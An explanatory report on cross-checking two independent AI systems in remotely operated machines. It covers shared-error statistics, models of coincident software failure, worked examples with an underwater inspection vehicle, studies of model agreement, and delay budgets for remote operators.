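# Cross-checking two independent AI systems in remote operations

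## What a two-system check is and what distance changes

In remote operation, a machine works in one place while a person, the operator, supervises it from another over a communication link and can stop or redirect it. Underwater vehicles, drones, delivery robots and unattended pumping stations can all run this way. When an AI system chooses the machine's next move, the operator often cannot tell whether it has chosen well, because the picture is poor, delayed or limited to what lies straight ahead. One remedy is a two-system check, in which a second AI system chooses a move separately, and a program compares the two choices and alerts the operator when they differ.

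The check starts with a question that has a definite answer, such as whether a robot may enter a corridor. The primary system, whose output the machine would act on, answers it using the sensor data. The second system, which can only raise an alarm and never steers the machine, answers the same question without access to the primary's answer or reasoning. Both answers go to the comparator, the rule or program that decides whether they agree. A comparator can range from a test for identical words to a third model that judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing. If the answers agree, the machine acts on them. If they differ, it goes into a safe hold (a state it can enter and stay in without harm while a person decides), and the operator takes over the question.

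### The four outcomes

An answer counts as right if a competent person with a full view of the scene would give it. Each case then ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Comparator's result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | Agreement | The machine acts correctly |
| One right, one wrong | Disagreement | The operator decides |
| Both wrong, with different answers | Disagreement | The operator decides, and neither answer is a safe guide |
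| Both wrong, with the same answer | Agreement | The machine acts on a wrong answer and nobody gets a call |

The comparator receives only the two answers, so it cannot tell the bottom row, a shared error, from the top one. A shared error is the only outcome in which a mistake gets past the comparator. How far an operator can trust an agreement therefore depends on the agreed error rate, the share of agreed answers that are wrong. Designers hope for independent errors, where one system being wrong on a case makes the other no more likely to be wrong on it. Independent errors still coincide now and then, but a shared fault, a common cause such as a bad sensor or the same training data, makes errors coincide more often.

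The two middle rows, where the systems disagree, still present problems for the operator. A disagreement does not show which system is wrong, and if it is the second system, the operator has answered a false alarm. If both are wrong in different ways, an operator who assumes that one of them is right will choose a wrong answer. This last case cannot occur when the question allows only "yes" or "no", because two wrong answers are then the same. Yes-or-no questions make the outputs easy to compare, but the comparator cannot detect any joint failure.

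Two right answers can also differ, for instance when two routes around an obstacle are equally good. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that runs many language models (AI systems that produce text) on the same application. The paper acknowledges that right answers can differ but still treats disagreement as strong evidence that something is worth checking. In one part of that work, a second model, which the team was trying out to save money, gave a different result on one item and exposed the first wrong translation the testbed had accepted. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults.

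Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, sorted cases by whether each of two models was right or wrong. They measured how low a probability the second model assigned to the words of the answering model's response, rather than comparing two finished answers. For one pair of small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure of improbability was highest when only the answering model was wrong. It then averaged 154 times its level when both models were right, and about nine times the mean of the other three outcomes. The answering model's own uncertainty was about the same across all four outcomes. With another pair, nearly equal in accuracy on trivia questions, the measure was worse than chance at identifying wrong answers, and Gorbett and Jana attributed cases like this to failings that the two models share.

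### Arrangements that resemble it

Asking one model the same question twice takes fewer resources than running two models. Language models usually draw their words partly at random, so repeated answers can vary, and a wide spread is a sign of uncertainty. Repetition is little help, though, when the model makes the same mistake every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied such cases with five small models and ten tasks that call for long answers. Where a single model's answers hardly varied, different models still disagreed more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

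Gorbett and Jana compared the methods by the chance that each ranks a randomly picked wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly picked right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the first model's answer with a second model's answer scored 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on a set of school arithmetic problems. Sampling one model ten times and measuring the spread scored 0.61 and 0.73. On trivia questions without a supporting text, sampling scored slightly higher, 0.80 to 0.79. These averages cover only pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points, so some of the advantage may come from the second model being better rather than different. The models were also small, and they were answering test questions, not guiding machines.

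A reviewer that has read the first answer also differs from a two-system check, though people often call both "a second opinion". In the same experiments, the second model read the first answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict on it. These verdicts scored between 0.51 and 0.60, close to chance on three of the four tests. The reviewers didn't work through the problem before giving their verdicts, and one that reasons at length may do better.

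Review is difficult partly because of anchoring, the pull that an earlier answer exerts on a later judgement. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) compared the answers that models committed to during a review with the answers the same models gave when they worked alone. Of 479 committed answers that differed from the solo answer, 270 matched the answer under review. Some of those changes were presumably improvements, but a comparator would count them all as agreement, and that agreement would mean less than agreement between two answers reached separately. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judge models gave lower scores when they had information about a prior evaluation, though the shift was small for two of the seven. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models lean toward accepting wrong solutions when they check their own work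 or that of a model from the same family.

There are degrees of separation between a reviewer and the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four:

- the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the work;
- it has no memory of earlier rounds of review;
- it is not subordinate to the model that did the work;
- it is a different model, which, the paper warns, does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

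A reviewer can meet all four conditions even if it has the primary system's finished work. A two-system check also requires the second system to answer before it receives any of the primary's output. Review is still useful for work such as a long maintenance plan, where two separately written versions would never match line by line.

Three systems can settle a disagreement by majority vote, which two cannot. If two systems output "open the valve" and one outputs "keep it shut", the machine can identify the outlier and act on the majority answer without waiting for anyone. Sailors had a similar rule for ships' clocks, which was to carry one or three but never two, because when two disagree nobody knows which to believe. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, treats the pair as a special case. It can detect a disagreement but cannot find a consensus, so either the system shuts down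 safely or some further recovery process takes over, which in remote operation usually means the operator.

Using three systems does not eliminate shared errors, however. If two of them make the same mistake, they outvote the one that was right. A designer can avoid this by having the system call the operator whenever any of the three disagrees, but this means more calls. If all three make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger a call, just as when two systems share an error.

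### Where the idea comes from

The two-system check is much older than the AI systems now used in it. In 1834, Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to separate and independent computers, preferably using different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that if two differently arranged computations agreed, one could be "quite secure" of the result. Avizienis recounts that the modern version began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. It was called N-version programming by 1977, when he and Liming Chen published on it. Separate teams write two or more programs from one specification, without contact with each other, and a decision program compares the outputs while they run. The founding conjecture was that separate work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults, but later experiments on independently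 written programs put this in doubt. By 1990, engineers had used the method in railway switching and airliner flight control. The method has strict isolation rules to prevent a fault from passing between teams through a shared manual or a casual conversation. These rules have no obvious counterpart when someone buys two finished AI systems from two suppliers.

### What distance changes

A person standing next to a machine can look at it, listen to it and press the stop button. A remote operator has less information and less direct control, and the check has to allow for that.

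Delay is the easiest part to state. A call to the operator helps only if

*t*(out) + *t*(person) + *t*(back) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(out) is the time the alert takes to cross the link, *t*(person) the time the operator needs to notice, understand and decide, *t*(back) the time the command takes to return, and *t*(harm) the time until the machine does damage. Even with no link at all the condition can fail. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the fuel injection of a car as a process too fast for live human supervision. Distance adds the two crossings, so a task slow enough for someone on site may be too quick for someone on shore. A safe hold relaxes the condition, provided the machine enters it by itself at the moment of disagreement. That is a reason to run the comparator on board. If it runs on shore, the machine needs either to wait for clearance before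 every step or to accept that a warning may come too late. Running everything on board has a cost as well, since the second system may then depend on the same sensors and power supply as the primary.

Distance can also limit telemetry, the data the machine sends back. A narrow link may carry only compressed images and a few readings, so the operator may have to settle a disagreement with less evidence than either system had. If the second system runs on shore, it is also limited to this data and may disagree with the primary only because an important detail was not transmitted.

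When the two systems disagree, a person on site can often settle the matter by looking. A remote operator has no direct view of the scene and can only request more data, such as another camera angle or a slower sonar pass. That data comes through the same sensors that may have misled one or both systems.

One operator may also be watching several machines, and a rate of calls that is manageable from one may be unmanageable from a dozen. Calls queue, and the operator, who has spent the last few minutes on a different machine, needs time with each call to work out what the machine was doing.

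Some machines cannot stop and wait safely. A hovering drone drains its battery, a boat without power drifts, and a truck stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. These machines cannot use safe shutdown, the simpler of the two responses Avizienis allows when a pair disagrees. The designer has to decide in advance what the machine does while it waits. It could follow the more cautious of the two answers, or the designer could add a third system so that a vote can decide. If neither option is acceptable, a check that ends in a call to a person may be unsuitable.

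Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, while oversight consists largely of detection, review and governance. In one of their examples of oversight, which is close to the two-system check, software monitors for anomalies, no one watches continuously, and a person who gets an alert can step in. In remote operation, then, oversight means that a likely error comes to the attention of someone who understands the situation and has the authority and time to act. The stop command and an automatic hold are both forms of control. Oversight that aims to prevent harm also requires control, because an alert doesn't prevent harm if the person who receives it cannot stop the machine. Manheim and Homewood also warn that people whose job is to approve decisions the automation has already made provide only a veneer of oversight.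 An operator who clicks "confirm" every time the two systems disagree is in that position.

### The inspection vehicle

In an invented case, an operator on shore supervises an underwater vehicle that inspects the legs of an offshore platform. The vehicle carries a camera and a sonar, and its link to shore is slow, so the operator sees a coarse still image some time after the vehicle took it. On each approach, the vehicle waits at a distance, moves in close to a weld, photographs it and backs away. Before each approach, the primary system and the second system separately judge whether the way in is clear, and each can answer only "proceed" or "hold". The comparator runs on board the vehicle.

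If both systems output "proceed", the vehicle moves in. If both output "hold", it stays where it is and tries again later or skips the weld. If they differ, it keeps its distance and calls the operator, who can look at the latest image, ask for another, and send the vehicle in or call off the approach. Waiting in open water, away from the structure, is safe as long as the current is weak and the battery lasts. If both systems output "hold" when the way is clear, the vehicle loses time and may miss the weld. The vehicle itself may be lost if a loose cable hangs across the path and both output "proceed", because the operator hears nothing until it is caught.

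## How much an agreement tells the operator

The agreed error rate depends on each system's own error rate, how common hazards are, and how often both systems are wrong on the same case. Testing the systems separately does not measure how often they are wrong together.

### The inspection vehicle in numbers

Suppose the underwater vehicle makes 10,000 decisions about whether to approach a weld. The vehicle and the figures are invented. A hazard blocks the way in 100 cases, and the way is clear in the other 9,900. Each of the two systems misses 20 of the hazards and wrongly outputs "hold" in 198 (2%) of the clear cases.

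If the vehicle relied on the primary system alone, it would get "proceed" 9,722 times. The way would be clear in 9,702 of those cases and there would be a hazard in the other 20, so the chance of a hazard after a "proceed" would be 20/9,722, or 0.21%.

If errors are independent, the second system also misses one in five of the 20 hazards the primary missed, so 4 get past both. Both systems output "proceed" on about 9,508 clear cases (98% of 98% of 9,900). The chance of a hazard after two "proceed" outputs is then 4/9,512, or 0.04%.

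Now suppose that both systems miss the same 15 hazards, perhaps thin cables against a dark background, and that each misses 5 that the other catches. Each system is as accurate as before, but the chance of a hazard after an agreed "proceed" is now 15/9,523, or 0.16%. The second system catches only a quarter of the hazards that the primary missed, compared with four fifths if their errors were independent.

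| | Primary alone | Pair with independent errors | Pair with 15 shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" with a hazard | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| "Proceed" with a clear way | 9,702 | 9,508 | 9,508 |
| Chance of a hazard after "proceed" | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Disagreements over a hazard | none possible | 32 | 10 |
| Disagreements over a clear way | none possible | 388 | 388 |
| Calls to the operator | none | 420 | 398 |

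The more dangerous pair disagrees less often. Every extra shared miss removes two disagreements, one where only the primary was wrong and one where only the second system was. Someone who chose the pair that agrees more often would get the one that lets almost four times as many hazards through. The drop from 420 calls to 398 would also be hard to notice, because most of the calls are false alarms with either pair.

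Shared errors also make the calls less useful. About one call in 13 concerns a real hazard when the errors are independent, but only one in 40 does when the systems share 15 misses. An operator who finds nothing wrong 39 times out of 40 has little reason to look hard at the next call.

The value of the second "proceed" can be written in terms of odds. Let *m* be the share of the primary's missed hazards that the second system misses too. Then

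odds of a hazard after two "proceed" outputs = (1/99) × (0.20/0.98) × (*m*/0.98).

The first factor is the odds of a hazard before either system has answered. Each of the other factors is the chance of "proceed" when there is a hazard divided by the chance of "proceed" when there is none. After the primary's "proceed" alone, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 485. A second "proceed" lowers them to 1 to 2,377 if *m* is 0.20, but only to 1 to 634 if *m* is 0.75. If *m* is 0.98, the second answer doesn't change the odds. If the second system misses every hazard the primary misses, an agreed "proceed" is very slightly riskier than the primary's "proceed" alone, because the second system's false alarms remove some hazard-free cases from the agreed group while all the missed hazards stay in it.

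Because of the first factor, a figure for one site may not hold at another. If hazards blocked 1,000 of the 10,000 approaches and neither system performed any worse, the pair with independent errors would miss 40 of them, and the chance of a hazard after an agreed "proceed" would be 0.46%. That is twice the risk of relying on the primary system alone in the quieter water.

The error rate for agreed outputs covers both "proceed" and "hold". If the two systems' errors are independent, they agree 9,580 times and are wrong in 8 of those cases, a rate of 0.08%. Four of the 8 errors are holds when the way is clear. There are 68 agreed holds in total, so an agreed "hold" is wrong about 6% of the time. A wrong "proceed" does far more harm than a wrong "hold", and a combined rate can obscure how often an agreed "proceed" is wrong, so it is better to state a separate rate for each answer.

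### Why separate development does not give independence

For the pair in the middle column, errors are independent among the hazards and among the clear cases, but not across all 10,000 decisions. Each system is wrong on 218 cases, or 2.18%. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on about 5 cases, but in the example both are wrong on 8. The number is higher because each system gets 20% of the hazards wrong, compared with 2% of the clear cases. When one system is wrong, the case is therefore more likely to be a hazard, and the other system is more likely to be wrong too.

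Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this observation into a general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of N-version programming. Their model starts with all the programs that separate teams might write to one specification and defines θ(*x*) as the probability that a program picked at random from them fails on input *x*. θ(*x*) therefore measures how difficult the input is for programmers in general. Two programs picked independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)².

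In use, though, the input also varies. Averaging over the inputs that the programs will meet gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. So two separately written programs fail together at least as often as programs with independent failures would, and exactly as often only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

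In an example with two coins, each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, the chance of two tails would be 0.25. It is 0.26 because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

The gap grows when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of a machine's cases are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.2. The average system is then wrong on 0.0209 of cases, or about 2%. Under independence, two systems would both be wrong on 0.0209² = 0.00044 of cases. The actual figure is

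0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0040,

which is nine times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the hard cases. Once one system is wrong, the chance that the case is a hard one jumps from 10% to 96%, and the chance that the other system is wrong as well rises from 2% to 19%. Perfecting both systems on the easy cases would make each of them a little more accurate, but would leave the joint error rate at 0.0040.

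*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the same effect with an emergency cooling system that needs at least one of its two pumps to start. If the first pump fails, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, some conditions stop every such pump, and in all other conditions every pump starts. If the conditions that stop the pumps occur 10% of the time, each pump fails one time in ten and so does the pair, whereas the pair would fail one time in a hundred if the failures were independent.

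Designers can be badly wrong if they assume that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and take a majority vote. For a plausible but made-up spread of difficulty across inputs, five programs cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders under independence. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee warn against reading such a low average failure rate as a sign of independence, which depends instead on the variance in difficulty across inputs.

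*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.0058 of uses. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.0037 of uses, about 110 times the 0.0000336 expected if their failures were independent. The second program works correctly on only about a third of the uses where the first one fails.

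Experimental evidence supports the general conclusion. Littlewood and colleagues recount that in the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. Still, groups of three that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably worse than some individual programs. The experiment gives good reason to expect some benefit from a second or third version, but not to assume how large the benefit will be for a particular pair.

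The Eckhardt and Lee model may still underestimate how often two AI systems fail together. It treats the systems as independent draws from everything that developers might build, so their failures on any given input are independent. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled pictures violate that assumption and can fail together more often than the variance of difficulty alone would predict. The model also gives no direct way to calculate the risk for a new pair, because measuring θ(*x*) would require running many separately built systems for the same job on the same cases.

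### Building the systems to find different cases hard

If shared difficulty is the problem, one remedy is to build two systems that struggle with different cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to cover this. A development manager might require two teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, for instance. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

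P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the inspection vehicle's primary system judges the route from the camera and struggles in murky water, while the second system uses sonar and struggles close to a tangle of steel. Suppose also that each condition occurs in 10% of cases, that the two never occur together, and that each system is wrong on 20% of its hard cases and 0.1% of the rest. Each system is then wrong on 2.09% of cases, as in the previous calculation. Both are wrong on about 0.004% of cases, which is about a tenth of the rate if their errors were independent and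 a hundredth of the rate if they found the same cases hard.

This advantage disappears quickly if the hard cases overlap. Suppose a tenth of the murky-water cases also involve a tangle of steel, so that 1% of all cases are hard for both systems. The joint error rate is then 0.00044, the same as if the systems' errors were independent. With any greater overlap, the two systems are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

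Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and suggest that the result may turn out to be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's programs. The correlation was negative in an experiment that planted errors deliberately, but the 2001 review calls that experiment rather contrived. Even with a positive covariance, a pair built with two different methods should fail together less often than a pair built with one, provided the methods are equally good on average and differ in which inputs are hard for them. Littlewood therefore treats identical difficulty as the worst case.

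The condition that the methods be equally good matters because method B may have very different weaknesses from method A and still be so unreliable that it fails on most of A's hard cases too. Two systems built with A would then be the better pair. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can also make a better pair than the two best methods available. A buyer who chooses only by score, or only by how different the systems look, can therefore end up with the wrong pair.

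All these formulas describe averages over systems that someone might build. The operator has one particular pair, for which Littlewood and colleagues give a similar equation:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of their actual failures.

For the 100 hazards in the vehicle example with shared misses, this gives 0.15 = 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.11. The first term uses only the separate miss rates. Calculating the 0.11, which accounts for most of the risk here, requires knowing which hazards each system missed.

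### Two image classifiers

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) tested a two-system check on neural networks. A primary "black box" system makes the decision, a separately trained secondary system performs the same task, and an arbitrator (called the comparator in this report) passes the case to a person when the two outputs differ enough. One experiment applied this framework to a car's steering. Another applied it to image classification and reported enough figures to calculate the agreed error rate.

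The experiment used ResNet-50 as the primary network and VGG-16 as the secondary. Each network labelled the images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in many categories, and the comparator checked whether their top choices matched. ResNet-50's top choice was wrong on 25.2% of images and VGG-16's on 29.0%, though these accuracy figures have only historical interest because both networks are now old. The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%.

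Fridman and colleagues then assumed that a person would correctly label every image on which the networks disagreed. Under that assumption, the error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to the same reviewer would have cut it only to 19.3%, so disagreement was a much better way than chance to choose images for review.

All the remaining errors were on images where the two networks agreed. They agreed on 76.7% of images, so the error rate on those images was 10.7/76.7, or about 14%. ResNet-50's labels were wrong one time in four overall, compared with one time in seven when VGG-16 agreed.

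Because each image has one correct label in this test, the published totals also determine how often the other outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 8.8% |
| Only VGG-16 right | 5.0% |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 9.5% |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 10.7% |

Both networks were wrong on 20.2% of images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 7.3%, and few of those errors would have matched because there were so many possible labels. When ResNet-50 was wrong, VGG-16 was also wrong about 80% of the time. In two out of five disagreements neither label was right, so an operator who had to pick one of them would have been wrong either way.

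Disagreement flagged 57.6% of the primary network's errors, which is useful, but the other 42.4% passed as agreements. The two networks seem to have had much the same weaknesses, although Fridman and colleagues were struck by how differently they behaved, given their similar designs and shared training images. Fridman and colleagues also claim that disagreement between two systems is enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily" if a person supervises the disagreements. That can be true of outputs such as steering angles, where the designer can lower the threshold until the person reviews nearly everything. With labels that either match or don't, even a perfect reviewer could not get the error rate below 10.7%.

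The person also had to review almost a quarter of all images. At that rate, an operator of the inspection vehicle would have to handle about 2,300 calls in every 10,000 decisions.

### A favourable case from language models

Newer models can do much better on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a preprint from July 2026, Liu found that agreement among language models picked out correct answers at least as well as reward models, which are networks trained to score the quality of a solution. For each problem, Qwen3-235B produced twelve candidate solutions. A panel of Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The method chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most panel members' answers.

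Liu compared this method with four reward models and with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from repeated runs of one model. All chose from the same candidate answers. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct answer.

| Test | Panel agreement | Best reward model | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition maths problems) | 96.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
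| AIME 2024 (30 harder maths problems) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30 harder maths problems) | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| GPQA (198 graduate science questions) | 35.9 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

The panel came first or joint first on every test, without needing a trained reward model. Its lead over the best reward model was small. The lead was not statistically significant on MATH-500 (*p* = 0.142), was within the noise on GPQA, and was a single problem on AIME 2025. The panel significantly beat the other three reward models on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Overall, agreement did about as well as the best trained checker in the study.

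Warning an operator is a different task from choosing the best of twelve candidates, and Liu's figures for unanimous panels are closer to what an operator needs. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of problems, and the agreed answer was right 99.5% of the time. On the AIME problems, no unanimous answer was wrong, but each set had only 30 problems, so there were few chances to find an error.

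On other subjects agreement was much less reliable. Unanimous answers were wrong 23% of the time on GPQA and 30% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Liu also reports a "shared-error floor", the share of all problems on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer, which is only 3.0% for GPQA. Both GPQA figures describe the same six errors, which are 3.0% of all 198 questions but 23% of the about 26 questions on which the panel was unanimous. The 23% is the relevant error rate for an operator who has just seen the systems agree.

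Liu examined all six cases. Two were correct answers that the grader had rejected because of their wording, which would lower the agreed error rate to about 15%. In one of the real errors, all four models gave a heat of formation per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram. The GPQA results also need some caution because Liu states that the grading compared the letters of multiple-choice answers, yet the answers in these six cases are quantities and phrases.

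The favourable results depend on the models making different errors. Liu measured the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail on the same problems. It averaged 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 across families, so even models from different families were far from independent. With size and average accuracy held equal, mixed panels beat repeated runs of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the models' errors differed little, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. Liu also notes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

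In Liu's test on AIME 2024, the mixed panels chose more right answers, but their level of agreement was a poorer guide to which answers were right than agreement among repeated runs of one model. Gorbett and Jana's comparison on MMLU favoured the second model instead. The studies measured different things, since Gorbett and Jana asked whether the first model was right and Liu asked whether the group's answer was right. Liu's result also rests on 30 problems. Still, it suggests that a method that chooses more right answers may not be better at warning the operator of wrong ones.

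Liu's mathematical model makes it possible to put a number on correlation for a pair. It treats difficulty as something that varies between problems, much as Eckhardt and Lee do. For two models with the same accuracy *a* and error correlation ρ, it gives

P(both wrong) = (1 − *a*)² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*).

Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and 1.2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47, both are wrong on 5.2% of questions, and 5.8% of the answers they agree on are wrong. At that correlation, agreement reduces the 10% chance of error by less than half.

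For questions with more than two possible answers, Liu's model adds *s*, the chance that a system that is wrong gives the wrong answer other systems also tend to give. The model assumes all other wrong answers differ, so two wrong systems match with probability *s*². If *s* is 0.5 and nothing else changes, only a quarter of the joint errors appear as agreements, and the agreed error rate falls to 1.5%. The remaining joint errors become disagreements, which add to the operator's calls.

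How often the operator is called depends heavily on the task. Liu also tried running two models on every problem and bringing in the other two only when the first pair disagreed. The pair disagreed on 3% of school arithmetic problems and on 60 to 70% of the AIME and GPQA problems. In a two-system check, each disagreement would mean a call to the operator instead of running two more models.

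## Deciding what to compare and what counts as agreement

The designer of a two-system check has to choose which outputs to compare and how large a difference counts as a disagreement. These choices determine which errors the check can catch and how often it calls the operator.

### Where the comparison can sit

There are four points in a remote machine's work at which two systems can each produce an output for comparison.

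| Output compared | What it can catch | What it misses | Where the comparator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the sensors ("cable, 3 m ahead") | An object that one system overlooks or misplaces | A bad plan based on a correct reading | Usually aboard, with the full sensor data |
| Proposed plan (a route to the weld) | A bad reading or bad planning that changes the route | Mistakes in turning the plan into commands | Ashore if the machine can wait, otherwise aboard |
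| Command before it goes out | A wrong unit, sign or target, and earlier errors that change the command | Anything that changes after the command leaves | Ashore for commands from shore, aboard for the machine's own |
| Report of what the machine did | A skipped weld or a false claim of success | The chance to prevent that error | Usually ashore |

Comparing sensor readings gives the operator the most specific information. If one system reports a cable and the other doesn't, the operator knows which part of the scene to look at again. But the systems may differ over details that don't affect the machine, such as which kind of shellfish grows on the platform's leg. Comparing commands leaves out such details, but the operator learns less about why the systems disagree. If they send different thruster commands, the operator can't tell whether they disagreed about a cable or about the current.

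Comparing outputs from a late stage, such as route plans, checks the earlier stages only if both systems carried them out separately. Suppose the second system receives the primary's list of obstacles and plans a route from it. If the primary missed a cable, both routes may run through it, and the comparator will report agreement. The second system has to start from the sensor data for a comparison of plans to catch such an error.

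A second system that reads only the primary system's inspection report can check only whether the report is internally consistent. If it works from the photographs and the position log, it can find that the vehicle photographed the wrong weld. The vehicle can then go back and photograph the right one if it hasn't left the site.

### The delay budget

Suppose the inspection vehicle moves at 0.5 m/s. The two crossings of the link take 3 s together, producing and comparing the answers takes 2 s, and the operator needs 20 s to decide. If the vehicle keeps moving until the operator's command arrives, it travels

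0.5 × (3 + 2 + 20) = 12.5 m

from the point where the systems took their sensor data. An automatic hold shortens this distance considerably.

| Arrangement | Time before the vehicle starts to stop | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves until the operator replies | 25 s | 12.5 m |
| Comparator ashore sends a hold command | 5 s | 2.5 m |
| Comparator aboard triggers the hold | 2 s | 1 m |
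| Vehicle waits for the comparison before moving | none | none |

The first three distances don't include the vehicle's stopping distance. The last arrangement is the safest if the vehicle can wait without drifting, but over 10,000 decisions, waiting adds 5.6 hours if the comparator is aboard and 13.9 hours if it is ashore.

The operator accounts for 10 of the 12.5 metres, so halving the link delay would save only 0.75 m. The difference is greater on roads. Waymo, in *Advice, Not Control* (2026), puts the median one-way delay between its driverless cars and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 m during two 250-millisecond delays, and would travel 278 m if a person took 20 s to answer.

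A delay budget should also use the worst case rather than the average. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies for their average and worst-case delays, though some gave neither. May Mobility reported a usual one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Several companies said their vehicles are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a remote assistant in time.

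### Remote cases from 2025 and 2026

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m two days later along routes planned by an AI model, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA. Engineers gave orbital images and terrain-slope data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which set the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could correct the route during the drive, and all checks on the plan had to be finished before the commands left Earth.

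Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes three of these checks. Claude criticised and revised its own route. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. Human drivers then reviewed the plan and made minor changes. They divided the route more precisely in one narrow corridor because ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

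None of these checks had a second AI system plan the route separately. The change in the corridor came from people with extra images, which suggests that a second system may be more useful if it has different data. Both accounts come from organisations that took part, and two successful drives are too few to estimate an error rate.

The Perseverance rover compares runs of the same program rather than the outputs of two independent systems. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, describe how the rover finds its position by matching panoramic photographs to a map made from orbit. The program runs on a fast commercial processor with no radiation protection, so radiation can change bits in its memory. The rover therefore runs the program at least twice, and its slower, radiation-hardened main computer compares the results.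 The rover first used the system successfully in regular operations on 2 February 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

The comparator runs on the hardened computer, which protects it from the memory faults it has to detect. But both runs use the same program, map and photographs, so a flaw in the matching method would affect both in the same way. The check is designed to detect memory faults, and agreement between the runs is only weak evidence that the method is right.

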